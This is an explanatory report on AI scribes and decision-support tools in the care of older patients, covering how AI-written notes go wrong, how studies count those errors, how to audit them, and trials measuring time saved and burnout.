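# AI-assisted clinical documentation and decision support for ageing populations: errors, human oversight and monitoring after deployment

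## What the tools do and why older patients matter

AI-assisted clinical documentation means using software to write, or help write, the notes that doctors, nurses and care workers keep about the people they look after. Its best-known form is the AI scribe, a program that records a conversation, transcribes it and drafts a note from the transcript. A related kind of software, decision support, gives a clinician or care worker information to act on, such as a possible diagnosis, a warning that two medicines clash, or an estimate of how likely a patient is to fall.

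Other people rely on a clinical note long after the conversation ends. A hospital doctor prescribes from it, a pharmacist checks prescriptions against it, and other software may take it as input. An error in the note can therefore lead to the wrong treatment weeks later, given by someone who wasn't present at the conversation. An organisation considering buying one of these tools has to ask separately whether it cuts paperwork and whether it makes patients safer, because it could do the first without doing the second.

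### Why older people's records are hard to get right

Older people use a disproportionate share of health care. In the United States, according to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, people aged 65 and over made up about 17% of the population in 2020 but accounted for about 37% of spending on personal health care. Spending per person was $22,356, nearly two and a half times that for working-age adults. The US Census Bureau estimates that the group had grown to 61 million people, or 18% of the population, by 2024. In England, the Department of Health and Social Care's 2021 review of overprescribing found that 15% of people took five or more medicines a day. It attributed around one in five hospital admissions among the over-65s to the adverse effects of medicines.

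These pressures are also part of why the tools exist. *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe* (Cresswell, Rose and colleagues, 2026), which evaluates a pilot in the English Midlands, lists ageing populations and long-term illness among the reasons health services are looking for efficiency.

Mrs Pryce, an invented patient, is 84. She has heart failure, which means her heart pumps too weakly and fluid collects in her legs and lungs. She also has early dementia and takes eleven medicines. She came home from hospital nine days ago, and today she is seeing her general practitioner (GP, the British term for a family doctor). Her daughter has come with her.

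When a patient has several illnesses, one symptom has several possible explanations, and treating one illness can make another worse. Mrs Pryce's water tablet eases her breathing, but it can also strain her kidneys and lower her blood pressure enough to make her dizzy when she stands up. A useful note has to record these connections, which a list of diagnoses alone leaves out.

She is also frail. Frailty is reduced reserve, usually in old age, that makes a person more likely to come to harm from illness or treatment. It also changes which details matter: that she has stopped going upstairs, which would be small talk from a patient of forty, may be the most important thing she mentions.

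Her record also lists eleven medicines, each with a dose, a time of day and a reason, and any of these details can go out of date. Using many medicines at once, commonly five or more, is called polypharmacy. The hospital doubled her water tablet from 40 to 80 milligrams, but the GP's list still shows 40, and her daughter has been filling the pill box from the old packet. Discrepancies like these are quite common after a hospital stay.

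Every handover between hospital, GP surgery, pharmacy and home-care agency creates another copy of the record, which can repeat earlier mistakes. Patients often catch these mistakes, but Mrs Pryce is less likely to because her memory is failing, so her daughter does much of the checking.

### The AI scribe, step by step

The GP begins by telling Mrs Pryce about the software. NHS England's guidance, *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, does not require explicit consent when the scribe is used for the patient's own care, but staff must tell the patient at the start and respect a refusal. If Mrs Pryce lacked the capacity to decide, staff would look for someone with legal authority to decide for her, or for an earlier objection. If they found neither, they would act in her best interests. Early dementia does not by itself mean that she lacks capacity, so the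 GP speaks to her first rather than to her daughter.

**Recording.** In *I'm a human doctor with human intelligence*, Gordon describes starting an app and laying her phone on the desk in her New Jersey family practice. An obvious failure at this step is missing something that was said. Mrs Pryce's GP stops the recording as her patient reaches for her coat, and at the door the daughter says, "Oh, and she fell on Tuesday." No later step can recover that remark unless the GP remembers it. The same is true of anything the GP sees but doesn't say aloud, such as the dent her thumb leaves in a swollen ankle.

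**Speech recognition** software converts the sound into a transcript. Drug names, accents and quiet voices cause errors, and some older people's speech is harder to transcribe for other reasons. Errors in small words may be the most dangerous. Gordon reports that scribes confuse "I do" with "I do not", which reverses the meaning of a sentence about chest pain but leaves it grammatical, so the text doesn't look wrong.

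**Separation of speakers.** The software also has to work out who spoke each sentence, which engineers call diarization. Here it has to tell apart three voices, because the patient's daughter is in the room as well as the doctor and the patient. Mrs Pryce says that she takes her tablets every morning, but her daughter says that she finds them still in the pill box on Sundays. If the software attributes both statements to Mrs Pryce, the note will not show that the two women disagree, which is the important finding. If the daughter mentions a blood clot she once had in her own leg, the software may also add it to her mother's medical history.

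**Drafting.** A large language model turns the transcript into a draft note covering what the patient reported and what the doctor found and plans to do. The model is a program that produces text by predicting likely words from patterns in a large body of existing text. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* distinguishes extractive drafting, which takes its content directly from the transcript, from abstractive drafting, which combines information into new wording. Some products also draw on the patient's existing record, so the new note can repeat an old error from that record.

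Two kinds of mistake at this step are omissions and fabrications. An omission is something important that was said but is missing from the note. The daughter mentioned in passing that her mother buys ibuprofen for her knee, but the draft leaves it out. A fabrication, which many writers call a hallucination, is something in the note that the conversation or record does not support. The draft includes "chest clear", though the GP never listened to the chest. Notes about heart failure tend to contain such a line, and the model added one.

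A tool can also fabricate information from an accurate transcript. The GP said she might stop spironolactone, another of the heart medicines, if the kidney tests were worse, but the draft note has "spironolactone stopped". NHS England warns of this confusion between the hypothetical and the actual. Gordon had a real case in which a patient with metastatic cancer did not believe he had cancer, and her scribe's note recorded that he had been misdiagnosed.

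**Review.** The GP now reads the draft. Human review is the check a person makes of one AI output before signing it or acting on it. NHS England expects it every time, soon enough after the conversation to be meaningful. Omissions are harder to find than mistakes that appear in the text. The GP can see "chest clear" on the screen and question it, but to catch the missing ibuprofen she has to notice a gap in a fluent, well-organised page, with the next patient waiting. Automation bias makes this harder. This is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement or the evidence should have led one to reject it.

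**Signature.** When the GP signs the note, she takes responsibility for every line, including those she did not write. Under NHS England's guidance, her practice may then delete the recording and transcript unless it needs them to monitor the tool. Deletion protects Mrs Pryce's privacy but destroys the only evidence anyone could later use to check the note, and an organisation should resolve that conflict before it starts using the tool.

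A scribe built into the electronic record can file the note directly. With a stand-alone app, as Cresswell and colleagues describe, the clinician copies the text across by hand and could paste it into the wrong patient's file. Many products also attach clinical codes (standard labels that let computers search records) and draft letters, so one mistake can leave the surgery in several forms on the same day. Eileen Kim, a specialist in clinical computing whom Gordon interviewed, worries that when a second AI tool reads the faulty notes, "it just propagates errors throughout the chart".

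Human oversight is wider than review, which deals with one note at a time. It covers all the arrangements that let people understand, correct, override and stop an AI system. At Mrs Pryce's surgery, it would include the GP's freedom to write the note herself, a way to report errors, and a named person who can switch the scribe off. Post-deployment monitoring means continuing to measure a tool's errors and effects while it is in ordinary use. Good trial results in March don't guarantee good performance in November, because the supplier may have changed the software by then. NHS England tells organisations to collect and analyse their own monitoring data independently of the manufacturer's.

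### Three kinds of decision support

Suppose the GP is unsure why Mrs Pryce has been more breathless since she came home. During the consultation, the GP can ask a language model, using a general chatbot such as ChatGPT or a feature inside the scribe, and get back possible causes or treatments in ordinary prose. The GP starts this exchange, and the advice depends heavily on what she types. If she does not mention the ibuprofen, the answer may not cover it.

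A scribe can begin to support clinical decisions without anyone planning it. NHS England cautions that free-text instructions may lead a note-taking product to suggest diagnoses or next steps, which can also affect its legal status. Some doctors already use scribes this way. *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care* (Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues, 2026) reports that 20 of the 216 current users who described what they did with their scribe mentioned help with clinical decisions, such as refining a diagnosis or cross-checking a plan.

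Medication review software works from a list of the patient's medicines rather than a conversation. Using this list, and ideally her diagnoses and kidney tests, it looks for wrong doses, duplicates, harmful combinations and drugs that no longer have a purpose. Conventional programs apply fixed rules, while a language model can attempt the same job from the text of the record. For Mrs Pryce, the software most needs to catch the ibuprofen, which makes the body retain salt and water and so works against her water tablet. But she buys it over the counter, so unless somebody has recorded it, the software will review only eleven of the twelve medicines she takes.

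A risk-scoring program automatically calculates a number for each patient from data already in the record, such as age, blood pressure, blood tests and past falls, and alerts staff when the number crosses a threshold. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), a US government survey report, uses the term predictive AI for statistical and machine-learning methods that classify people or score their risk. For a fall-risk score, a low threshold sends nurses to patients who would not have fallen, but a high one misses some who will. Errors and omissions in the record also affect the score. For example, a program that counts previous falls will miss any that staff did not record.

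### How many clinicians and hospitals use them

Survey estimates of AI scribe use among British GPs range from 14% to 40%. *Ambient AI in primary care* found that 14% of 1,003 GPs were using one in August 2025. Blease, Garcia Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence adoption and the future of the primary care profession*, surveyed 1,004 GPs through the same doctors' website in January 2026. Just over half used generative AI (software that produces text or other content) in their clinical work, and 21% of the whole sample (212 GPs) used it for real-time notes. Derksen and colleagues, in a survey published in May 2026, found that 40% of 598 GPs were using a scribe and another 23% had tried one and stopped.

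Respondents to that survey were younger and more often male than the GP workforce, but weighting the answers raised the estimate only from 40% to 43%. The other two surveys relied on volunteers from a website. For early 2026, the evidence supports only a rough estimate of between a fifth and two-fifths.

How staff came to use scribes may matter more to an organisation than the exact share who use them. Among current users in Derksen and colleagues' survey, 63% had chosen their scribe on a colleague's recommendation, and only 26% gave as a reason that their practice had commissioned it. Managers deciding whether to introduce a scribe may find that staff are already using one.

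Policymakers in England are trying to catch up. In January 2026, NHS England announced a registry of 19 AI notetaking suppliers (*NHS backs AI notetaking to free up more face-to-face care*, 2026). The suppliers certify themselves, and NHS England checks only that their submissions are complete and endorses none of them, so the registry is a starting point for buyers' own checks. NHS England later promised support for a national rollout, beginning with hospital appointments that need no overnight stay (*NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times*).

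American doctors report similar levels of use. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 28% of physicians used AI for billing codes, charts or visit notes, and 17% used it for help with diagnosis. The survey's headline figure of 81% includes doctors who knew of AI tools in their practice but didn't use them; 72% used at least one. In a January 2026 survey by Doximity, which runs a network for physicians, 29% of respondents used AI scribes or similar voice tools, up from 20% the previous April.

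Hospital figures are higher, partly because they count institutions. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) found that 62.6% of hospitals using Epic, the country's largest electronic record system, had adopted a scribe by June 2025. But it counted every hospital in a health system as an adopter if the system had installed a scribe or was still installing one, so a pilot at a single clinic could mean that all the system's hospitals were counted.

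Risk scores are older and more widely used. Chang and colleagues report that 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI within their electronic records in 2024, up from 66% a year before. About nine in ten of those hospitals used it to predict how inpatients' conditions would develop or what risks they faced. Hospitals that belonged to a larger system were much more likely to have it (86%) than independent ones (37%). All of these counts come from doctors and hospitals, and none covers care homes or home-care agencies.

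## Counting errors in AI-written notes

Published error rates for AI scribes differ in which mistakes are counted and what the count is divided by. Mrs Pryce's draft note contains two false statements ("chest clear" and "spironolactone stopped") and omits the ibuprofen. If the note has 30 sentences and is the only one audited, an auditor could truthfully report that 7% of its sentences are false, that it contains three errors, or that 100% of audited notes contain an error.

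Error rates sound most reassuring when given per sentence, but a low rate per sentence can still mean that a large share of notes contain an error. Asgari and colleagues (2025) had 50 doctors check 12,999 sentences from notes written by language models. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that the doctors found fabrications in 1.47% of note sentences and omissions in 3.45% of transcript sentences, and adds that the work has ties to a vendor. If each note had 30 sentences and fabrications fell at random, about 36% of notes would contain at least one fabrication. Real errors probably cluster in bad notes, which would lower that share.

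### Auditing a note against the conversation

An auditor needs the recording and the draft exactly as the scribe produced it. An organisation that normally deletes every recording when the clinician signs the note has to arrange in advance to keep a sample lawfully. The scribe's own transcript is a poor substitute for the recording. If the software misheard a drug name, the transcript and the note will both have the wrong drug, and comparing them won't reveal the error.

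Omissions are hard to spot in a finished note, so it helps if the auditor, before opening the draft, listens to the recording and writes down what the next clinician would need to know. The auditor then checks whether the recording supports each statement in the note.

Fox and colleagues use a scheme from earlier audits to sort errors into omissions, additions (fabrications), wrong output (something the speakers discussed but the note records incorrectly), and irrelevant or misplaced text. They also grade severity, and call an error critical if it would plausibly change clinical action or safety.

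Auditors should decide how to count arguable cases before they start. For example, they should settle whether it is an omission if ibuprofen appears in the history but not in the medication list, and whether the scribe may turn "I get puffed on the stairs" into "breathless on exertion". Two people should also audit at least some of the notes separately, because clinicians often disagree about what counts as an error. Fox and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Bergman and colleagues in which ten clinicians judged whether flagged documentation errors were genuine. Their agreement was 0.24 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

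### One note in three

Fox and colleagues ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, which they call A, B and C. Fifty-seven were recordings of British GP consultations between real clinicians and actors playing patients, and 45 were simulated American outpatient visits. The team wrote the other 40 and, in 30 of them, planted details that scribes tend to mishandle. One product wrote two versions of each note, which brought the total to 565 notes.

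An AI model, Claude Opus 5, then checked every note twelve times. In each of eleven passes it looked for one kind of error, such as a wrong dose, and in the twelfth it looked for anything else. It proposed 13,678 candidate errors and rated 5,898 as important enough to review further. Two models from different companies, one of them Claude Opus 5 again, tried to refute each of these using the full note and transcript, and a third model decided the cases where they disagreed.

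After screening, 618 candidate errors remained. Of the 565 notes, 177 (31.3%, 95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%) contained at least one. The total of 618 overstates the number of separate errors because two passes could find the same one. Grouping the duplicates gives about 265 distinct errors by one method and 352 to 529 by another. Duplicates don't affect the share of notes, since each note is counted only once.

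**Allergies and medicines** made up the largest group, with 111 findings. One clinician advised up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, but the note recorded 500 mg up to four times a day, half the maximum the clinician had advised. The scribe changed Cetraben, a moisturiser, to cetirizine, an antihistamine, and one patient's ibuprofen to nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, and the scribe recorded an aspirin allergy. That entry could lead a hospital to withhold aspirin during a heart attack. The software has many more chances to make such mistakes when a patient takes eleven medicines rather than one.

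**Invented examinations** appeared in notes of remote consultations, where no examination could have taken place. Two of the three products recorded patients' descriptions as clinicians' observations. Fox and colleagues counted 42 such findings, from ten consultations. In one telephone call, the clinician said that they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't, yet the note had an examination section describing the rash. Anyone who reads that note later will assume that a clinician looked at the skin.

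**Plans recorded as done** repeat the mistake made with Mrs Pryce's spironolactone. In one case, a receptionist still had to book an electrocardiogram (a tracing of the heart's electrical activity), but the note recorded it as performed in clinic that day. Nobody is likely to chase a test already recorded as done. In another case, a clinician offered a choice between two antibiotics, and the note listed both as prescriptions. These two groups contain 46 findings, and an AI model applying the severity scale graded 44 of them critical.

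Some smaller groups of errors matter a good deal for older patients. In one consultation, the clinician gave sudden weight gain as a reason to make contact urgently, but the scribe listed it as a reason to book a routine appointment. In someone with heart failure, sudden weight gain can mean that fluid is building up, so for Mrs Pryce this would be among the worst errors on the list. Another 53 findings, all from one product, were diagnoses that the clinician had given the patient but that were missing from the note.

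The remaining large groups were invented identities (93 findings) and invented dates (44). When a patient's name was inaudible, one scribe called the patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy. The software changed "yesterday" to August 9, 2026, which it calculated from the day the researchers ran the consultation. None of the products had access to a patient record, whereas a scribe built into the electronic record would normally have the patient's name and the date. Without these two groups, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8% (20.8% to 29.0%).

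Giving a scribe access to the patient's record solves some problems and creates others. Meijer and de Jong (2026), in *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, describe a scribe built into the Epic record at their Amsterdam hospital. It can match a spoken "diuretic" to the furosemide 20 mg on the patient's medication list. But it also turned pantoprazole, a stomach medicine, into *plantenzorg*, the Dutch for plant care, and after a heart patient talked about their cancer history, one draft included advice to continue chemotherapy. The link to the record could harm Mrs Pryce, because the GP's list still has the old dose of her water tablet. If her daughter says "the water tablet" and the software fills in 40 milligrams, the note will look more precise but give the wrong dose.

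### How strictly the reviewers judged

The 31.3% depends heavily on what the AI reviewers accepted as an error. Fox and colleagues tested this by having the stricter of their two models rejudge all 1,295 candidate errors from 115 of the notes under a more lenient instruction, with the same evidence and settings. The original instruction was to refute a candidate if that was at all defensible, and to refute it when uncertain. The lenient one was to decide whether a reasonable reviewer would want the point corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable.

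| Reviewer and instruction | Candidates upheld | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter model alone, strict instruction | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| Gentler model alone, strict instruction | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models, with a third settling splits | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Stricter model alone, lenient instruction | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The same notes from the same products could therefore be reported as having errors in "one in four" or "nearly all" cases, and neither is the true rate. The lenient count includes many cases of untidiness. For text under the wrong heading, 88.5% of candidate errors were upheld under the lenient count, compared with 4.3% under the strict one. But the strict count also excluded real errors. Fox and a second clinician reviewed 13 candidates that the models had rated important and then rejected, without knowing which ones these were, and judged all 13 to be genuine.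 The 31.3% is best read as the share of notes with an error that is hard to dispute, and the share with an error worth correcting is higher.

Under the strict instruction, the reviewing models upheld only 6.1% of candidate omissions, compared with 32.2% of candidates about a wrong dose or measurement and 24.6% of those about fabricated content. A dose can be checked directly against the transcript, but calling something an omission means judging that it should have been in the note. The models also rejected an omission if the missing fact appeared anywhere else in the note, even though a pharmacist who reads only the medication list would miss it there. This was the reason for 10 of the 40 rejected omissions that the team checked.

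This explains much of an apparent contradiction in the literature. Omissions made up 23% of the errors Fox and colleagues counted, but between 54% and 86% in the earlier, human-reviewed audits they used for comparison. When they counted notes instead of errors, 15.4% had at least one omission, close to the 18% that Taylor and colleagues (2026) found when physicians checked 356 of their own AI drafts. A buyer shouldn't conclude from the 23% that omissions have become a minor problem.

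Suppliers' own figures also depend on how errors are counted. Fox and colleagues cite one supplier's research team that cut the share of flagged notes from 35.2% to 9.1% by counting reasonable clinical inferences as supported. Another supplier reported errors in 24.4% of its AI notes when an automated reviewer checked them and in 6.2% when clinicians judged the same notes unaided. A third advertises that its scribe captures 90.2% of the relevant information, but it counts information as missing only if the gap is major or critical. NHS England's guidance requires an organisation to obtain the supplier's error rate before adopting a scribe. The organisation should also ask for the written definition of an error, who applied it, and whether they checked drafts or notes a clinician had already corrected.

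### Who did the counting

Fox works at Composo, where the study took place without outside funding. The authors declare that they build evaluation tools commercially, so they gain if buyers believe that scribes need checking. That is a reason for some caution about a title like *One note in three*. However, they used none of their own commercial products for the measurements, and they published the instructions, the computer code and all 618 findings with the matching lines from the transcripts. Anyone with an account at a scribe supplier can run the same audit. It cost them about $530 in AI charges, but an organisation using real consultations would be sending whole transcripts to two AI companies and would need agreements in place first.

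Two clinicians checked only 33 of the 618 surviving errors. Fox, a physician, upheld 20 of 21, and a clinician with no other role in the study upheld 12 of 12. Including the rejected candidates, they accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw. The study doesn't show whether nearly everything the models flagged was real or whether clinicians tend to agree when shown a possible error.

The material includes no real patients, and the research team expects real consultations to be longer and messier. The overall error rate also depends on the mix of consultations, since the rate was 43.4% for the British recordings, 28.3% for the American ones and under 20% for the scripts the team wrote. Scribe A made errors in 21.3% of its notes, against 40.4% and 42.3% for the other two products, but it worked from a written transcript while they worked from audio, so these figures don't reliably rank the products.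 All the errors were counted in drafts, before a clinician could correct them.

### Are notes written by people any better?

Fox and colleagues had no human-written notes to compare with the AI drafts, a third of which had an error. People also forget things, copy old text forward and write down examinations they didn't do, so that rate could be better or worse than ordinary practice.

In the most direct test, from the US Veterans Health Administration, Reddy and colleagues (2026) gave 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians the same audio recordings of five acted primary care visits. Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them. University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports that the human notes scored higher in every case. The gap was widest for a back pain visit, for which Federal Practitioner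 gives average scores of 43.8 out of 50 for the human notes and 20.3 for the AI notes. That recording had background noise, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. Another visit was a heart failure follow-up with a nurse, much like the appointments Mrs Pryce will have.

No author disclosed a tie to a scribe company. The clinicians in this test wrote from a recording, with no patient in the room and none waiting outside, and the paper acknowledges that this was not a real clinical environment. A GP finishing her notes in the evening may do worse. The raters assessed the AI notes unedited. Taylor Anderson, a clinical computing specialist who led an earlier audit of five scribes, told Federal Practitioner that nobody had yet studied the edited note that enters the record.

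In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, Palm, Manikantan and colleagues (2025) tested Suki AI's scribe on 97 recordings of real visits from the company's files. All five authors list an affiliation with Suki AI. They had a specialist physician write a note for each visit from the recording and transcript, and two reviewers compared it with the scribe's note without knowing which was which. The reviewers found fabrications in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes, but they preferred the AI note more often (47% to 39%) and rated it more thorough and better organised.

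The direction of that result deserves some trust, because a company has little reason to exaggerate how often its own product makes things up, but the size deserves less. One physician wrote all the human notes in each specialty, so the 20% reflects the habits of five people, none of whom had met the patients. Reviewers marked fabrication only as present or absent, so a trivial embellishment counted the same as an invented allergy. The team also used only recordings with nothing in them that could identify the patient, which left 126 of 930 visits. Conversations full of relatives' names and past hospital stays, as an 84-year-old's tend to be, were probably more likely to be excluded.

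In other comparisons, AI notes scored about the same as human notes or better. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compares 18 pairs of notes from an outpatient clinic, in which the AI notes averaged 37.1 out of 40 and the clinicians' 34.6. A review, *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, describes a study of 710 emergency visits that found notes from an AI scribe and human scribes similar in quality for adult patients. These results are hard to reconcile with Reddy and colleagues' if one kind of note is better in general, but less so if the ratings depend on the sound quality, how rushed the human writer was, and whether the raters cared more about completeness or accuracy.

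On current evidence, unedited AI drafts seem to contain more fabrications than notes a physician writes carefully from a recording. We do not yet know how they compare with notes a tired clinician writes from memory. An organisation can find out for itself by recording some consultations, with patients' consent, before it introduces the AI scribe, and auditing the clinicians' own notes by the same rules as the AI drafts.

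### What a quality score measures

Reddy's and Palm's teams both scored notes using versions of the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9), which is widely used in research on AI scribes. In the original version, a rater scores a note from 1 to 5 on each of nine qualities: up to date, accurate, thorough, useful, organised, comprehensible, succinct, synthesised and internally consistent. The total ranges from 9 to 45. Researchers often drop or add items, so some totals are out of 40 and others out of 50.

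Every item in the score counts equally, which is a serious drawback for anyone worried about safety. In the comparison of 18 pairs, the AI notes rated higher overall despite slightly lower accuracy (4.67 against 4.83), because they were better organised and more thorough. A wrong dose might lower a note's score by one or two points, and tidy headings can offset that loss.

Raters also need to know what happened in the consultation to score a note for truth or completeness. *AI-Assisted Medical Documentation in a Multilingual Swiss Health Care System* used AI models as raters, and for eight of the ten items they had no reference to check against. Because those scores reflect how plausible and well written a note seemed, as the researchers state, a fluent fabrication would score well.

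Studies differ on how closely two raters agree when they score the same note. *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation*, a study of human-written notes, describes the scale as highly reliable. Other results are much worse. Fox and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Walker and colleagues in which two raters scored each of 220 emergency department notes. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.07, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, so one rater's score barely predicted the other's. In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer*, pairs of junior doctors rated AI summaries of telephone calls about heart attack patients and gave identical scores 62% of the time. Raters who mostly give fours and fives will often match by chance, and after the researchers corrected for this, agreement averaged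 only 0.19 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

Palm and colleagues report high agreement, above 0.7 on every item in three of their five specialties. They used a statistic that compares the spread between raters with the spread that random scoring would produce. On a five-point scale, random scores have a variance of 2. If one rater gives a note 4 and another gives it 5, the variance between them is 0.5, so agreement is 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75. Two raters could therefore differ by one point on every note and still appear to agree well. One of the cardiology raters did score consistently lower than the rest.

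In both studies, the same person scored both kinds of note, so a harsh rater would take points off both and distort the comparison less. Reddy and colleagues' gap of more than 23 points out of 50 is therefore hard to attribute to the scale alone. Palm and colleagues' overall difference, 4.25 against 4.20 out of 5, is too small to base any decision on. PDQI-9 averages from different studies can't be compared with each other, although readers of suppliers' brochures may be tempted to do so.

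AI-written notes can be rated highly and still contain errors. In *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, Ha, Choon-Kon-Yune and colleagues (2025) tested six products on four standard consultations. They rated the notes from all six good to excellent on their own three-point scale, but none of the products was consistently free of errors. Side conversations and extra speakers made the results less accurate, which matters for clinics where patients bring family members. An organisation choosing a scribe for older patients will learn more from a list of the errors and their severity than from an average score.

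### How many notes to check

The number of notes to audit depends on what the organisation wants to know. To estimate a rate *p* to within a margin *d*, with 95% confidence, the usual formula is

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

If a manager expects a rate near Fox and colleagues' 31% and wants to estimate it to within 5 percentage points, *p* is 0.31 and *d* is 0.05, so the audit needs about 329 notes. At twenty minutes a note, checking them would take a clinician about 110 hours. AI tools can do part of the checking, though they are much weaker at spotting omissions. A smaller audit gives a less precise estimate. For example, the interval from Fox and colleagues' sample of 115 notes ran from 20.5% to 36.6%.

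The formula is valid only if each note is an independent draw. Notes by the same doctor resemble each other, so 329 notes from three enthusiastic doctors give a less precise estimate than 329 spread across the whole staff. The formula also applies to all patients together. If only 100 of the notes belong to people over 75, the margin for that group is about 9 points either way, and a scribe that did noticeably worse with them could go undetected. An organisation that mainly cares about its older patients should decide how many of their notes it needs and draw that sample separately.

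Comparing products requires even more notes. If one product has errors in 31% of notes and another in 20%, auditors need about 240 notes from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

Serious errors are rarer, so an audit can miss them. If auditors check a random sample of 300 notes and find no error that could have seriously harmed a patient, the true rate could still be about 1%, because at that rate a sample of 300 would contain no such error about one time in twenty. Dividing 3 by the number of notes checked gives this approximate upper limit. At a 1% rate, a group of surgeries that writes 2,000 notes a week would produce about 20 drafts with such errors each week.

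## Measuring the effect on clinicians' time and workload

Clinicians need time to find the errors in drafts, and that time reduces whatever the scribe saves. Suppose Mrs Pryce's GP writes 20 notes a day at 4.5 minutes each, or 90 minutes in all. A scribe that cuts this by 10% saves her 9 minutes. If she then spends an extra minute checking each draft, she loses 20 minutes and ends the day 11 minutes worse off. The general formula for the daily saving is

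*n* × (*s* × *t* − *c*)

where *n* is the number of notes, *t* the usual minutes per note, *s* the share of that time saved, and *c* the extra minutes of checking per note. With these figures, the GP breaks even at 27 seconds of checking.

If the 10% saving already accounts for checking, however, the GP gains 9 minutes, and subtracting 20 minutes for checking would count it twice. Readers of a published time saving therefore need to know whether the measured time included the clinician's reading of the draft.

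### What each measure can miss

Most studies use the electronic record's activity log to measure the time clinicians spend in notes. Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, explain that Epic's standard method stops counting after five seconds of inactivity. It counts time spent typing corrections, but may miss time a doctor spends reading a draft closely without touching the mouse. Time-motion studies, in which an observer times clinicians with a stopwatch, can avoid this problem. Researchers at Singapore General Hospital chose this design for *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*.

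Total record time also covers reading old letters, ordering tests and answering messages. It can show whether work has moved from the note to another part of the record, but it includes a lot of work that a scribe doesn't affect.

Measured after-hours work depends on which hours the software counts. Epic's "pajama time" counts weekday charting before 7 a.m. or after 5:30 p.m., plus unscheduled work at weekends and on holidays. A GP who finishes her notes at her desk at 5:25 p.m. instead of at home later reduces her pajama time without necessarily working less. A few clinicians who work very late can also account for much of the average.

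Researchers measure perceived workload and burnout with questionnaires, and respondents know whether they have an AI scribe. Clinicians who hope to keep it have a reason to answer favourably. The share of staff counted as having burnout also depends on a cut-off score, so small improvements in many people's scores can look like a large number of recoveries.

If managers fill the saved minutes with extra patients, the clinician's day is no shorter, even though the increase in weekly visits may look like higher productivity.

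### Two randomised trials

In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties at UCLA to use one of two AI scribes or to work as usual. The two-month trial began in November 2024. The table gives the change in each scribe group compared with the control group, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Outcome | Nabla | Microsoft DAX Copilot |
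|---|---|---|
| Time in note | −9.5% (−17.2 to −1.8) | −1.7% (−9.4 to +5.9) |
| Task load (0 to 400) | −31.7 (−63.8 to +0.4) | −39.9 (−71.9 to −7.9) |
| Work exhaustion (0 to 4) | −0.23 (−0.46 to +0.01) | −0.32 (−0.55 to −0.08) |
| Mini-Z, a burnout and work environment score (10 to 50, higher is better) | +2.69 (+1.14 to +4.23) | +2.83 (+1.28 to +4.37) |

The AI scribe Nabla saved time, but any saving from DAX, another scribe, was too small to detect. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that Nabla users' average time per note fell by 41 seconds, from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds, while the control group's fell by 18 seconds without a scribe. Nabla therefore saved about 23 seconds a note, or just under eight minutes over 20 notes.

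These averages include many visits without a scribe, since doctors used Nabla in only 29.5% of visits and DAX in 33.5%. If the whole 23-second difference came from the visits with Nabla, it saved about 78 seconds in each of them. This figure is rough because the doctors chose which visits to record.

DAX users saved no measurable time, yet their task load and exhaustion fell at least as much as Nabla users' did. A scribe may relieve a strain that isn't reflected in time spent, such as having to remember everything until the patient leaves, or people who receive a new tool may tend to report feeling better. The trial can't separate these explanations, and Lukac and colleagues say larger trials need to confirm the burnout results.

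The other trial, reported in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026), took place at UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's health system. All 66 practitioners, 48 of them physicians, received a scribe called Abridge, but they were randomly assigned to start in week 1, 7 or 13 of the 24-week trial. In this stepped-wedge design, those still waiting served as a comparison for those who had started, until week 13.

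According to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*, a combined score for exhaustion and disengagement fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale (95% interval 0.25 to 0.62). Professional fulfilment rose by 0.14 points (0.004 to 0.28), but this increase did not meet the trial's threshold for statistical significance. Xi (2026), in *Ambient artificial intelligence effectively reduced work exhaustion among healthcare providers*, gives a p-value of 0.04 for fulfilment. The researchers had divided the usual 0.05 threshold equally between two main outcomes, so each needed a p-value below 0.025.

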